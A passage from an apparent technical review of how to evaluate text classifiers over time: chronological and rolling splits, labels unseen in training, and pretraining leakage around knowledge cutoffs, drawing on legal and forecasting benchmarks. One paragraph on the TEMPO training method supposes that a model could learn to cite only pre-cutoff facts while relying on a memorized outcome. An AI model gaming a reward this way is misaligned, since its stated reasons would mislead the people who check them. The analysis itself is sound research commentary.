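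*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a small move of the boundary can matter. Liu trained three models to predict clicks on online advertisements, using 40.4 million displays from ten days in October 2014. One chronological split used the first five days for training, and the other moved that five-day window forward by one day. Each split used the four days after its training window for testing, and a random split of the whole period served as a comparison.

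| Boundary | Training rows (random split: 4.00 million) | Inflation in AUC on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After day 5 | 3.34 million | 0.0135 to 0.0141 |
| After day 6 | 3.95 million | −0.0009 to 0.0008 |

A researcher who tried only the later boundary and looked only at the next day would have found no inflation. Training size explains part of the difference, because the random split had 20% more rows than the earlier window and only 1% more than the later one. It doesn't explain all of it, since the same models from the later window showed inflation of 0.0087 to 0.0189 on the third and fourth test days. Liu used the same test days for both windows where they overlap, but the two next-day tests fall on a Sunday and a Monday, when clicks may not be equally predictable.

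### Rolling evaluation step by step

Rolling evaluation replaces the single boundary with a series of them:

1. Divide the collection into periods of equal length, numbered 1 to K, each with enough texts to test on.
2. Pick a starting period t, late enough to leave a useful amount of training data before it.
3. Train on periods 1 to t − 1, and use period t for stopping and tuning.
4. Refit on periods 1 to t with the chosen settings.
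5. Test on period t + 1 and record the score.
6. Increase t by one and repeat until period K has served as the test set.

This gives a series of scores (S₃, S₄, ..., S_K if t starts at 2) and their mean. The individual scores matter as much as the mean because they show whether one bad year caused a low average.

Santosh and colleagues used two-year periods for laws and one-year periods for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They report scores from 1992 for the UK laws, 1987 for the EU laws and 2004 for the judgments, since earlier periods had too few texts. They describe training on data up to and including period t, and also using period t as the development set. Taken literally, this would base early stopping on texts the model had trained on, so the steps above keep the training and development sets separate until the refit.

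Testing only one period ahead suits a user who retrains every period. For a user who retrains less often, Holzinger and Colletti extend the idea to a matrix in which Mᵢⱼ is the score on period j of a model trained on everything up to period i. The diagonal cells Mᵢᵢ measure performance on held-out texts from the newest training period, and the cells with j > i measure performance on later ones. The decay is the difference between the two averages:

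decay = mean(Mᵢᵢ) − mean(Mᵢⱼ for j > i).

For an error measure, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. The average over later periods gives the most weight to the earliest models. With ten periods, the model trained only on period 1 fills nine of the 45 cells, and the model trained up to period 9 fills one. On the Amazon reviews, the average error of the recurrent networks grew by 0.242 for models trained on the earliest reviews, but no recurrent network had a decay above 0.128 over the whole matrix. Averaging only cells the same distance ahead avoids mixing short and long forecasts.

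### Fixed and rolling results on six legal tasks

Santosh and colleagues used both kinds of evaluation to test a way of training that they call ChronosLex. Ordinary training shuffles all the years together. ChronosLex trains the model on one period after another, so it sees the newest texts last. This can make the model forget older texts, so they combined it with five methods from continual learning, a field that studies how to train a model on new data without erasing what it learned before:

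- **EWC** penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier periods.
- **Experience replay** mixes stored older texts into each new period's training data.
- **A-GEM** also stores older texts, and limits updates that would raise the error on them.
- **LoRA** freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices.
- **Adapters** freeze the pretrained weights and train small modules inserted between the layers.

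Results on the fixed split were mixed, but the paper states that under rolling evaluation all five methods beat both ordinary training and plain period-by-period training on every metric and dataset. For each task, the table counts how often the five methods beat ordinary training across three metrics.

| Task | Fixed split | Rolling evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
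| UK laws, 69 topics | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Human rights cases, articles violated | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Human rights cases, articles alleged | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| All tasks | 70 of 90 | 86 of 90 |

The claim is therefore nearly right. The four exceptions all concern the articles alleged in human rights cases. EWC, A-GEM and LoRA scored 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than ordinary training in macro-F1, and adapters scored 0.1 points lower in micro-F1. Many of the gains are also small. On the EU laws with 21 topics, the five methods gained 0.5 to 0.7 points of micro-F1, while the scores had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. Because all the methods are tested on the same periods, comparing them period by period is a better test of such small gains than comparing their averages.

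Plain period-by-period training is a clearer example of how a single boundary can mislead. On the EU laws with 127 topics, it beat ordinary training on all three metrics with the fixed split but did worse on all three under rolling evaluation. However, the two evaluations differ in more than the number of boundaries, because the rolling one includes test periods from decades earlier, for which the models had far less training data.

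LoRA did best overall under rolling evaluation, but its success may also have little to do with dates. Training fewer weights can prevent overfitting whatever the order of the training data, and the comparison includes no LoRA model trained on shuffled years. The same doubt applies to adapters. In *LexTempus*, two of the same researchers, T.Y.S.S and Vuong (2025), later dropped the fixed periods. Their model starts with one adapter and adds another whenever the incoming legal text differs enough from what came before. They report better results than other methods on text from the human rights court and EU case law, but they tested text prediction and generation, not classification.

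### Groups of years or groups of labels

Santosh and colleagues also tested three methods meant to make a model rely on patterns that stay the same over time, and concluded that these methods do worse than ordinary training. That holds for most of the rolling results, but all three beat ordinary training in micro-F1 and mRP at predicting which articles were violated in human rights cases. One of them, invariant risk minimization (IRM), raised micro-F1 from 69.3 to 76.3, the largest gain of any method in the rolling results. Its macro-F1 fell from 51.4 to 48.7, so it did better on common articles and worse on rare ones.

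Chalkidis and Søgaard had earlier found that IRM and spectral decoupling were the two best methods on a chronological split. The two studies disagree largely because they apply IRM to different groups. IRM penalizes a model whose best predictions would differ between groups. Santosh and colleagues made each group a window of consecutive years, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard made each group the texts with a given label. The scores below are macro-F1 on the EU laws, with the fixed chronological split. BERT-LWAN is a version of BERT that picks out the relevant words separately for each label.

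| Study | Model | Groups | Topics | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Small BERT | Labels | 100 | 40.7 | 54.8 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Small BERT-LWAN | Labels | 100 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| Santosh and colleagues | BERT-LWAN | Windows of years | 127 | 44.2 | 40.7 |

Grouping by label mainly helps rare topics. With BERT-LWAN, which already handles rare topics better, the gain shrinks from 14.1 points to 4.0, close to the 3.3 points LoRA gained in the other study. Grouping by years makes the model discard patterns that change, and in law the recent patterns may be the useful ones.

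Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, scored below ordinary training under both kinds of grouping, with 27.8 when the groups were labels and 40.1 when they were windows of years. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the weights of rare labels, which training seldom updated, shrank almost to zero.

It isn't clear that any of these gains come from resisting drift, because Chalkidis and Søgaard report random-split scores on these collections only for ordinary training. Better handling of rare topics might raise the random-split score just as much and leave inflation unchanged.

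### Labels that appear only after the boundary

Labels that first occur after the boundary, like the 371 topics in the EU laws, limit the score an ordinary classifier can reach. If u of the L labels in the test set are new, its macro-F1 can be at most (L − u)/L, which is 0.90 when 10 of 100 labels are new.

Removing test labels that don't occur in training raises the scores but also removes part of the drift that the split is meant to measure. Keeping them and reporting a separate score for the labels that do occur in training is more informative. The placement of the development set also matters. If a topic first appears during the development period, the model gets examples of it only if it is refit with the development data.

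Short test periods cause the opposite problem, because some labels that occur in training are missing from the test. If the model never predicts such a label either, the label's F1 is 0/0, which some software counts as zero. On the EU laws with 127 topics, ordinary training had a macro-F1 of 44.2 on the fixed split and 35.6 under rolling evaluation, although its micro-F1 hardly changed (66.8 and 66.2). Topics missing from some two-year periods and the small training sets of the early rounds could each explain part of that gap. Researchers should therefore state how they score absent labels and use the same list of labels in every comparison.

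### Classes from different periods

A plain chronological split can fail when the classes come from different periods. If every rumour in a collection is newer than every ordinary post, a training set made of the oldest 70% may contain hardly any rumours, and a test set made of the newest 20% may contain only rumours. The stratified chronological split in *It's about Time* avoids this by splitting each class separately. For Twitter 16, it puts the oldest 144 posts of each class in the training set, the next 21 in the development set and the newest 40 in the test set.

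Stratifying can also correct a development set that happens to have an unrepresentative mix of classes. In the plain chronological split of PHEME, rumours make up 35% of the training posts and 41% of the test posts, but only 12% of the development posts. Tuning on this development set will favour a model that seldom predicts a rumour. In the stratified split, rumours make up 34% of all three sets.

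The method has two drawbacks. It fixes the share of each class in the test set, which nobody knows in advance in real use, so the score doesn't reflect changes in label frequency. And when the classes have no overlap in time, a model can score well by recognizing the period instead of the rumour, because the newest rumours may still resemble older rumours more than they resemble posts from the other period. No split can fix this second problem, so the researcher would need to collect posts of both classes from the same months.

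### A procedure for building a split

1. Date each text by when a user could first have had it, and keep all texts from one contract, lawsuit or news event together.
2. Decide how long the model will be in use before someone retrains it, and make the test period about that long.
3. Count the texts and labels in each period. If a boundary falls on an unusual event, keep it but add others on either side. If the classes don't overlap in time, collect more data or use a stratified split and say so.
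4. Set aside the newest texts as the test set, and use the period just before it for development. If there is enough data, hold out a separate tune set for early stopping.
5. Choose the settings, then refit on everything before the test period with the number of passes fixed.
6. Score the test set once, and report the labels that occur in training separately.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with several earlier boundaries, and report every score as well as the mean.
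8. Publish the boundary dates and the list of texts in each set, so that others can test on the same ones.

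## Does a date split still work for models pretrained on later text?

Even a correctly made date split can test a model on texts from its pretraining data, because the boundary date applies only to the labelled examples. The model is usually pretrained on a large general collection of text with its own end date, called the knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff falls after the boundary date, the model may have learned from text written during the test period.

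The test judgments in Pu and colleagues' human rights benchmark run from the end of 2021 to March 2026. For a model with a training cutoff of December 2025, only about three of those 51 months come later, and they would contain roughly 170 of the 2,897 test cases if the court decided cases at an even rate.

### What the model may have read

Text from the test period can help a model in different ways:

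- **It has seen the input.** The pretraining collection contains the test document, such as a regulation, but not the topics that the benchmark asks for. The wording is familiar, but the model still has to work out the answer.
- **It has seen the answer.** The collection contains the outcome, for instance in a news report of a ruling. The model can then recall the answer.
- **It knows the period.** The collection contains neither the document nor its label, but the model has learned from other texts that SOFR replaced LIBOR or what a lockdown is.

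LEDGAR takes its labels from headings in the contracts, so a model pretrained on those contracts has already been exposed to both the inputs and the labels.

All three are leakage if the researcher claims to show how well a system built in 2019 would have handled contracts from 2022. General knowledge is harder to judge when a firm wants to know how well today's model will handle next year's contracts. The firm can use everything the model learned before its cutoff, but the model won't have read anything about next year. In a test on contracts from 2022, the model has the advantage of having read about that year.

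### BERT and ChatGPT on older benchmarks

*It's about Time* acknowledges that BERT and its relatives came out after the four rumour benchmarks, which implies some leakage. It gives two reasons why these models beat logistic regression on the date splits: this leakage, and the fact that they are stronger models in general. The experiment can't separate the two. On Twitter 15 and Twitter 16, any leakage helped little, since BERT scored close to chance on the newer posts. On PHEME and Weibo, leakage could account for part of BERT's larger lead over logistic regression under the date split. A control would be a model of the same size and design whose pretraining text ends before the test posts begin.

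BERT is also newer than the EU laws in MultiEURLEX, but it still lost 25.6 points when Chalkidis and colleagues split the laws by date. Pretraining on general text from the test period did little to help a classifier whose labelled examples ended in 2010.

LEGAL-BERT's pretraining text is more likely to include test documents. The model came out in 2020, and the newest test texts in LexGLUE date from 2019. Its pretraining text comes from EU legislation, human rights judgments, US court opinions and EDGAR contracts, the same sources that supply most of the benchmark. No one appears to have published a count of how many test documents it contains. A researcher could match the document identifiers and then score the overlapping and remaining test texts separately.

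*ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (Chalkidis, March 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained on far more text, on about 1,000 test texts from each LexGLUE task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the first ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered to developers. The model received an instruction and the possible labels, and for three tasks Chalkidis also tried adding eight solved examples. The scores are micro-F1.

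| Task | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, eight examples | Fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases, articles violated | 55.3 | not tested | 70.0 |
| Human rights cases, articles alleged | 62.8 | not tested | 80.4 |
| SCOTUS | 43.8 | not tested | 76.4 |
| EUR-LEX | 32.5 | 24.8 | 72.1 |
| LEDGAR | 70.1 | 62.1 | 88.2 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 41.4 | 64.7 | 96.0 |
| CaseHOLD | 59.3 | not tested | 75.3 |
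| Published average | 49.0 | | 78.9 |

The published averages match harmonic means, which give more weight to the weakest tasks. The ordinary means are 52.2 and 79.8, so the gap is about the same with either mean.

All the dated test texts were more than three years old when Chalkidis ran the test, and he doesn't discuss whether ChatGPT had read them. Its scores are too low for it to have memorized the whole benchmark, but it could have memorized parts. ChatGPT did best on LEDGAR, where reading the filing would have revealed the label. That may explain the result, but so may the labels themselves, since ones such as "Governing Law" plainly describe the clause. Testing ChatGPT on contracts filed after its training cutoff would show which explanation is right.

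### Measuring leakage around a knowledge cutoff

A model scoring lower on texts from after its cutoff than on earlier texts is not reliable evidence of leakage, because scores can fall over time without it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested five leading models on questions about future events from ForecastBench. It used only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have read the answers. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff than about events a year later.

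The researchers prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage. Let m be the average squared error on questions resolved before the cutoff, m₀ the error the model would have made without leaked information, and L the error that leakage removed. Then

m = m₀ − L.

The test measures only m. If m is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, m₀ could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, and the inflation anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions doesn't narrow these ranges.

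Questions also differ in difficulty from month to month. To correct for this, the researchers compare each forecast P with c₀, the forecast that a crowd of people made before the outcome Y was known:

s = (c₀ − Y)² − (P − Y)².

If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80%, and the event happened, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A positive score means the model beat the crowd.

Either the training cutoff or a control model can then serve as a reference for estimating leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, but memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in scores there points to leakage. A control model is one that can't have read any of the answers. Its scores may also drop between the earlier and later questions, but not because of leakage. The inflation B is the tested model's drop minus the control's drop, and the leakage-adjusted score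 is the measured score minus B.

Suppose a model gets 82% of older rulings right and 70% of newer ones, while the control model gets 74% and 69%. The drops are 12 and 5 points, so the estimated leakage, B, is 7 points and the adjusted score on the older rulings is 75%. This works only if both models' scores would have dropped equally without leakage. The researchers found no significant leakage in a newer model when they used a well-matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

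Even a faint memory of the outcome can raise a score considerably. In the researchers' model, leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. If b₀ is the squared error of the honest forecast, leakage reduces it by

b₀ · w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, the error falls by 75%. For example, a 40% forecast made without leakage for an event that happened has an error of 0.36. Moving it halfway to the truth gives 70%, with an error of 0.09. Leakage therefore lowers the error most on questions where a forecast made without it would have been far off.

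### Testing the method on planted leaks

The researchers checked the method on two copies of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. They trained both further on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. The inflation was about zero for questions with no planted documents, about 0.01 for questions with one and 0.063 for questions with 64.

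The score dropped at the cutoff by 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other copy. The true inflation averaged 0.024 per planted question. Much of the excess drop arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy trained on them learned to favour "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the drop larger. A drop at the cutoff can therefore show that leakage occurred, but subtracting it from the score may overcorrect.

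The method found no significant drop at the cutoff of any of the four leading models tested, with two newer models as controls. A second comparison, against forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made in real time and that therefore can't contain leaks, found a significant drop for GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is December 2025. The drop was 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 of the 399 questions came from before the cutoff. The tests that found no significant drop don't prove that the other models are free of leaks, because they could detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger.

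This method needs documents from before and after a model's pretraining cutoff. LexGLUE has none from after 2019, so all its dated test texts predate the cutoffs of current models. It also lacks a crowd forecast, so a researcher would need another measure of difficulty that leakage can't affect, such as the score of a classifier pretrained only on older text.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

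A model's explanation of its prediction can contain facts from after the date it is supposed to be predicting from. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break each explanation into single claims and look up when each claim first became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each claim influences the prediction. The leaked share is the total influence of the leaked claims divided by the total influence of all claims, ignoring signs. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first leaked, the share is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

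They applied this with Qwen3.5 to 100 court cases, 137 basketball salaries and 100 rankings of company shares at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. For the court cases, the prediction date fell between the oral argument and the decision. All four versions instructed the model to use only information from before the prediction date. Scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Version | Court cases: leaked share | Score | Salaries: leaked share | Score | Shares: leaked share | Score |
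|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 11.7% | 0.815 | 58.5% | 0.635 | 26.0% | 0.704 |
| Instruction and self-check | 5.6% | 0.813 | 11.3% | 0.555 | 10.2% | 0.602 |
| Instruction and date-limited search | 32.5% | 0.835 | 61.7% | 0.889 | 73.3% | 0.724 |
| Search and checking of claims | 5.9% | 0.818 | 12.8% | 0.695 | 12.2% | 0.613 |

Court cases had the lowest leaked share in every version. Removing leaked claims hardly changed the score on them, while the score on stocks fell by 0.102 with the self-check. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that earlier rulings and the case file already give a good basis for predicting a judgment. Alternatively, the model may still rely on a memorized ruling without mentioning it, which the method can't detect because it covers only what the model writes down.

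Leakage can also be severe in individual cases even when the average is low. With the instruction alone, the most influential claim had leaked in 17 of the 100 court cases. In Joyce Hargress's appeal over disability benefits, all five claims described the court's ruling against her, and the model gave her no chance of winning. After the self-check removed those claims, the model gave her a 15% chance.

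However, that example may not be pure recall. The model dated the ruling to 11 January 2018, but the paper dates it to 27 February. The model may have invented a ruling and got the outcome right because appeal courts tend to defer to the officials who decide such claims. The paper also describes its legal cases as Supreme Court cases, but this one comes from a federal appeals court.

### Instructions, search and further training

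The first row of the table shows that telling a model to ignore later facts isn't enough. Search tools with a date limit can increase leakage. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 827 forecasting questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models they used. The leaked share was between 0.2% and 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-limited search, so nearly all the leaked facts must have come from the search results. Web pages often carry the wrong date, and their owners edit them after publication. In a benchmark of court decisions, a page dated before the ruling may therefore mention the outcome.

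Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead train the model to rely on earlier evidence. They generate several answers to each question and count the leaked claims in each, meaning claims that came from after the prediction date. If any answer contains a leaked claim, each answer's reward is e^(−0.5n), where n is its number of leaked claims. The reward depends on accuracy only when none of the answers contain leaked claims. Across three tasks and two models, this training reduced leaked claims to 0.6–3.7% of all claims. On court cases, the share fell from 2.2% to 0.7% for one model and from 2.1% to 0.6% for the other. These figures count every claim equally, so they aren't comparable with the influence-weighted shares in the table.

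A model may rely on leaked knowledge for its predictions even if its explanations show none. Training rewards accurate predictions on past events as long as the explanation cites only old facts, so a model that remembers a ruling could learn to pick the old facts that point towards it. Scoring the trained model on cases decided after its cutoff would be a good test, because it can't remember those rulings. Zhang and Stadie ran 90 such cases, but report results only for models without this training, which scored 0.707 and 0.647, compared with 0.757 and 0.675 on older cases. Their later work on leakage shows that such a gap could come from leakage or from legitimate knowledge of the earlier period.

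### Models pretrained on dated slices

Another remedy is to keep later text out of the weights. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) pretrained six small language models from scratch, each on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question with a date, the system leaves out the models from later periods and combines the predictions of the rest. On 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, this produced up to 15% fewer wrong answers from after the question's date.

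Time limits on training text also reduce general ability. On eight standard tests, the best combinations of the six models averaged 0.496, even though they could use all six, while a single model trained on all the text averaged 0.525. Each of the six was trained on between 8.7 and 24.8 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion for the single model.

The slices follow the dates on which a crawler collected the pages. A page collected in 2016 may have been online since 2009, so each slice mixes old text with new. This leaves less text about the period itself, though it doesn't let in future text. The two-year slices also make the limit imprecise. According to the abstract, the system excludes every model whose period ends after the date of the question. But according to the description of the method, it excludes only models from later periods, so a question about 2021 could reach a model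 trained on text written in 2022.

Ideally, a researcher would pretrain a model on text up to the boundary date and then fine-tune it on the training set. This would remove leakage through the weights, and Thomas and colleagues' models for single years show that it is feasible at a small scale. But the test would then measure the performance of a small model, not the commercial one a law firm would use. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model for every boundary date, and developers who sell access to their models seldom provide versions with earlier cutoffs.

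### Testing only on texts from after the cutoff

Testing on texts written after the knowledge cutoff is the simplest remedy, and it works without access to the model's weights. Its main drawback is that few such texts are available. Someone has to collect and label new ones for each new model, and the test set may cover only a few months, which makes small differences between models hard to detect. Such a test also doesn't measure how well the model will do several years later.

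A model's pretraining cutoff may be uncertain. For one of the models in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, the researchers knew only the year. Leaving a margin of a few months after the published cutoff reduces the risk of leakage but excludes more test texts. If the model can search the web, the researcher also has to turn off search or restrict it to a fixed collection of dated documents.

New texts may still resemble what the model has read. In LEDGAR's split by date, for example, a contract filed after the cutoff can reuse an older template.

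### A coding benchmark with no sharp drop

Not every leakage check finds a sudden change in scores. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 programming problems in which the program has to send queries to get the information it needs. To look for leakage, Li and colleagues computed the average success rate on problems released in or after a given year, then moved that year forward. The rates for six models changed gradually, which they take as a sign that no single boundary in time explains the scores.

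Their method would smooth out a sharp drop, though, because it averages over all problems from a starting year on. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year from 2018 to 2023 and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with equally many problems in each year. The average is 55% starting in 2018, 50% starting in 2022, 46.7% starting in 2023 and 40% starting in 2024. The 20-point drop thus appears as a gradual decline of at most 6.7 points per year. Plotting each year's score separately would show the full drop.

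Leakage around a cutoff does occur in coding. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems dated by contest, the method from *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* detected drops of about nine points at the cutoffs of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no significant drop for either model at the other dates tested. This doesn't contradict the InteractBench result, because these two models are from 2024 and InteractBench contains a different kind of problem.

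### When the newer text misleads

Later text can also make a model worse at older cases. In January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events occurred, so a 2023 judgment about a 2016 guarantee may rest on the old law.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TALD-Bench, built from 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must name the correct version of each provision that applies. The score is the number of correct provisions divided by the number that either the court or the model named. If the court cited three provisions and the model named two of them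 and one other, it scores 2/4, or 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. In 69% to 94% of the errors, weighted by the number of provisions in each case, the model applied the Code where the court had applied an earlier statute. The models had nonetheless learned the old law. Given the text of a provision, they identified which of two statutes it came from at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between versions.

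A reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from below 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 0.13 or lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the rules but apply the newer law by default. They compared the reminders only on old-law cases, so part of the gain may come from a general shift towards older statutes, which would lower scores on new-law cases.

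This result also suggests that the models had not simply memorized the judgments. All of the judgments were issued before GPT-5.4's cutoff of August 2025, and a model that remembered them would have cited the old law where the court did. But GPT-5.4's best score on those cases without a reminder was 0.237.

A split by judgment date would hide this weakness, because old-law and new-law cases appear in the same three years. Suppose a model scores 0.75 on new-law cases and 0.15 on old-law cases. If nine in ten test cases fall under the new law, its average is 0.69, which looks respectable. Reporting a separate score for each version of the law that governs the cases makes the problem visible.

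## When is a random split the better choice?

A random split is the better choice when the texts a model will label come from the same years as its training texts. For example, a court's staff might label 2,000 randomly chosen old judgments and want a classifier to label the rest. With a chronological split, they would test the classifier only on the newest of those 2,000, although it has to label judgments from every year.

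The UK laws in Chalkidis and Søgaard's study are labeled with topics used for archival indexing. If an archivist uses a classifier to label the remaining laws, the random-split score is a better estimate of its performance than the chronological score, which was about 9 points lower in micro-F1, but only if the unlabeled laws are spread over the years in the same way as the labeled ones. If most of the unlabeled laws are recent, the chronological score is the better estimate.

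Duplicates complicate the estimate because a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Mu and colleagues found pairs of vaccine tweets that became identical once they had replaced user names and links with standard markers. An archivist can copy a label to an identical text without a classifier, and so should remove exact copies before the split. Near-duplicates are less of a problem if the staff chose the 2,000 judgments at random, because unlabelled judgments are then about as likely as test judgments to resemble a training judgment. If the staff labelled whole batches of similar cases, near-duplicates inflate the score.

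### Keeping rare labels in every set

A purely random split can put every text with a rare label in the same set. *Large Scale Legal Text Classification Using Transformer Models* (Shaheen, Wohlgenannt and Filtz, 2020) addressed this problem for two collections of EU laws, JRC-Acquis (20,382 documents) and EURLEX57K (57,000). In the standard split of EURLEX57K, 163 topics appear in the test set but not in the training set. JRC-Acquis had no standard split, so earlier papers had split it differently, which made their scores hard to compare.

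Shaheen and colleagues used iterative stratification. The algorithm starts with the rarest topic and gives each law on it to whichever set is furthest below its share of that topic, then repeats this with the rarest remaining topic. They published the resulting sets, which hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the laws. On EURLEX57K, BERT's micro-F1 was 0.751 with the standard split and 0.760 with the stratified one. The paper doesn't explain how the dataset's creators made the standard split, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of dates.

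Stratification can't put a topic with only one or two laws in all three sets. Giving each set the same label shares also hides changes in label frequency over time. A longer test period would give a chronological split more examples of rare topics, but it would also include laws further in time from the training data. Publishing the list of texts in each set makes systems comparable, and this works equally well for a chronological split.

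Before training the classifier, Shaheen and colleagues trained BERT further on the text of every law in the collection, including the test laws, but without the labels. An archivist can do the same because all the texts are on file from the start, but someone building a classifier for next year's laws can't train on their text in advance.

### Tasks that time hardly affects

A random split also does little harm when scores barely depend on the date, as on BioASQ and several of the vaccine collections. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, studied four English tasks in which the correct answer doesn't change with time:

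- finding the names of people, places and organizations in tweets from 2014 to 2019
- restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences from 1987 to 2004
- deciding whether an Amazon review from 2001 to 2018 is positive
- identifying the section of a *New York Times* article from 1987 to 2004

They split the tweets into one-year periods and the other collections into three-year periods, with equal amounts of data in each period. They trained a model on one period at a time and tested it on every later period, averaging the results over three runs. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores. The "oldest" model was trained on the first period and the "newest" on the second-to-last.

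| Task | Oldest model, tested on the second period | Oldest model, tested on the last period | Newest model, tested on the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Review sentiment | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Newspaper sections | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

Newspaper sections were the only task with a statistically significant loss over time. On review sentiment, the models did significantly better on later reviews. Yet the newest model beat the oldest on the last period in every task, by 1.2 to 8.4 points. Old training data can therefore hurt performance even when scores rise over time, because the later texts may be easier.

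Pretraining explains some of the stability. When Agarwal and Nenkova used a network that started from random word vectors, its F1 fell from 59.7 to 48.0 on newspaper sections and from 21.8 to 10.1 on names in tweets. RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps with all the test periods, which might have helped it. But GloVe and ELMo, two older pretrained word representations, predate nearly all the tweets, and models built on them also showed no significant change over time on that task. The study doesn't cover tasks where the correct label changes, such as applying a statute that the legislature has since amended.

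Evidence on newer models is mixed. GPT-5.6 did better on recent texts in one collection and worse in another. Thomas and colleagues also trained their own small language models, then trained them further on scientific text from a single year. For biomedical papers, training on the most recent year always gave the best results on the next year's papers. For a broader collection of scientific preprints, it did so in only 12 of 18 tests.

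More capable models don't necessarily hold their accuracy better over time. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about statutes, cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release. Holzinger and Colletti similarly argue that the features that make a model accurate within its training period are the first to fail later. A researcher with dated texts needs at least one split by date to find out whether the passage of time lowers a given model's accuracy on a given task.

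### One test set or many

Researchers can also draw several random splits and measure how much the score varies between them. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that changing the split affects scores much more than changing the random starting weights, and it recommends using several random splits instead of one fixed test set. Gorman and Bedrick argue for random splits for a similar reason.

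*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares 20 training runs on one fixed split of simulated data with 20 runs on 20 different splits. The runs on the fixed split all share an error that more runs on that split don't remove.

A single chronological split can mislead because scores can vary widely between test years. In Agarwal and Nenkova's experiment on names in tweets, the RoBERTa models scored between 67.8 and 69.3 on tweets from 2018 and between 77.8 and 80.0 on tweets from 2019, whichever year they had trained on. A researcher who tested only on 2019 would report a score about ten points higher than one who tested only on 2018. The spread of scores across repeated random splits of all six years would not show this difference, since every test set would contain a similar share of each year.

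Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, tested which evaluation procedure best predicts a classifier's performance on the tweets that come next. They used nearly 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages, labelled negative, neutral or positive by native speakers. They divided these into 138 pairs, each with an earlier block of tweets and the next 10,000 (or fewer, at the end of a collection). With each procedure, they estimated a classifier's F1 from the earlier block alone and compared the estimate with its actual F1 on the later tweets.

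| Procedure within the earlier block | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.030 too high |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.008 too high |
| Testing only on tweets later than the training tweets | 0.009 to 0.013 too low |

All the cross-validation procedures in the table keep the class proportions the same in each part. In blocked cross-validation, each test part is a run of consecutive tweets, and the classifier trains on the tweets before and after it. Blocked cross-validation had significantly smaller errors than random cross-validation, and its errors were not significantly different from those of the best date-ordered procedure.

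The date-ordered estimates were probably too low because the classifiers behind them trained on only part of the earlier block, while the final classifier trained on all of it. Blocked cross-validation is therefore a reasonable compromise for a small collection, where a split by date would leave too little data for training. But the experiment covers only the next 10,000 tweets, so it doesn't show how well any of the procedures predicts performance years later.

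### Retraining every year

A chronological split can also understate the performance of a system that its users retrain often. In an invented example, a court sorts new judgments with a classifier that it often retrains. The classifier scores 82 on judgments from the training years, and its score falls by 2 points for every year after the training data ends. A random split gives 82. A chronological split with a five-year test period gives yearly scores of 80, 78, 76, 74 and 72, which average 76.

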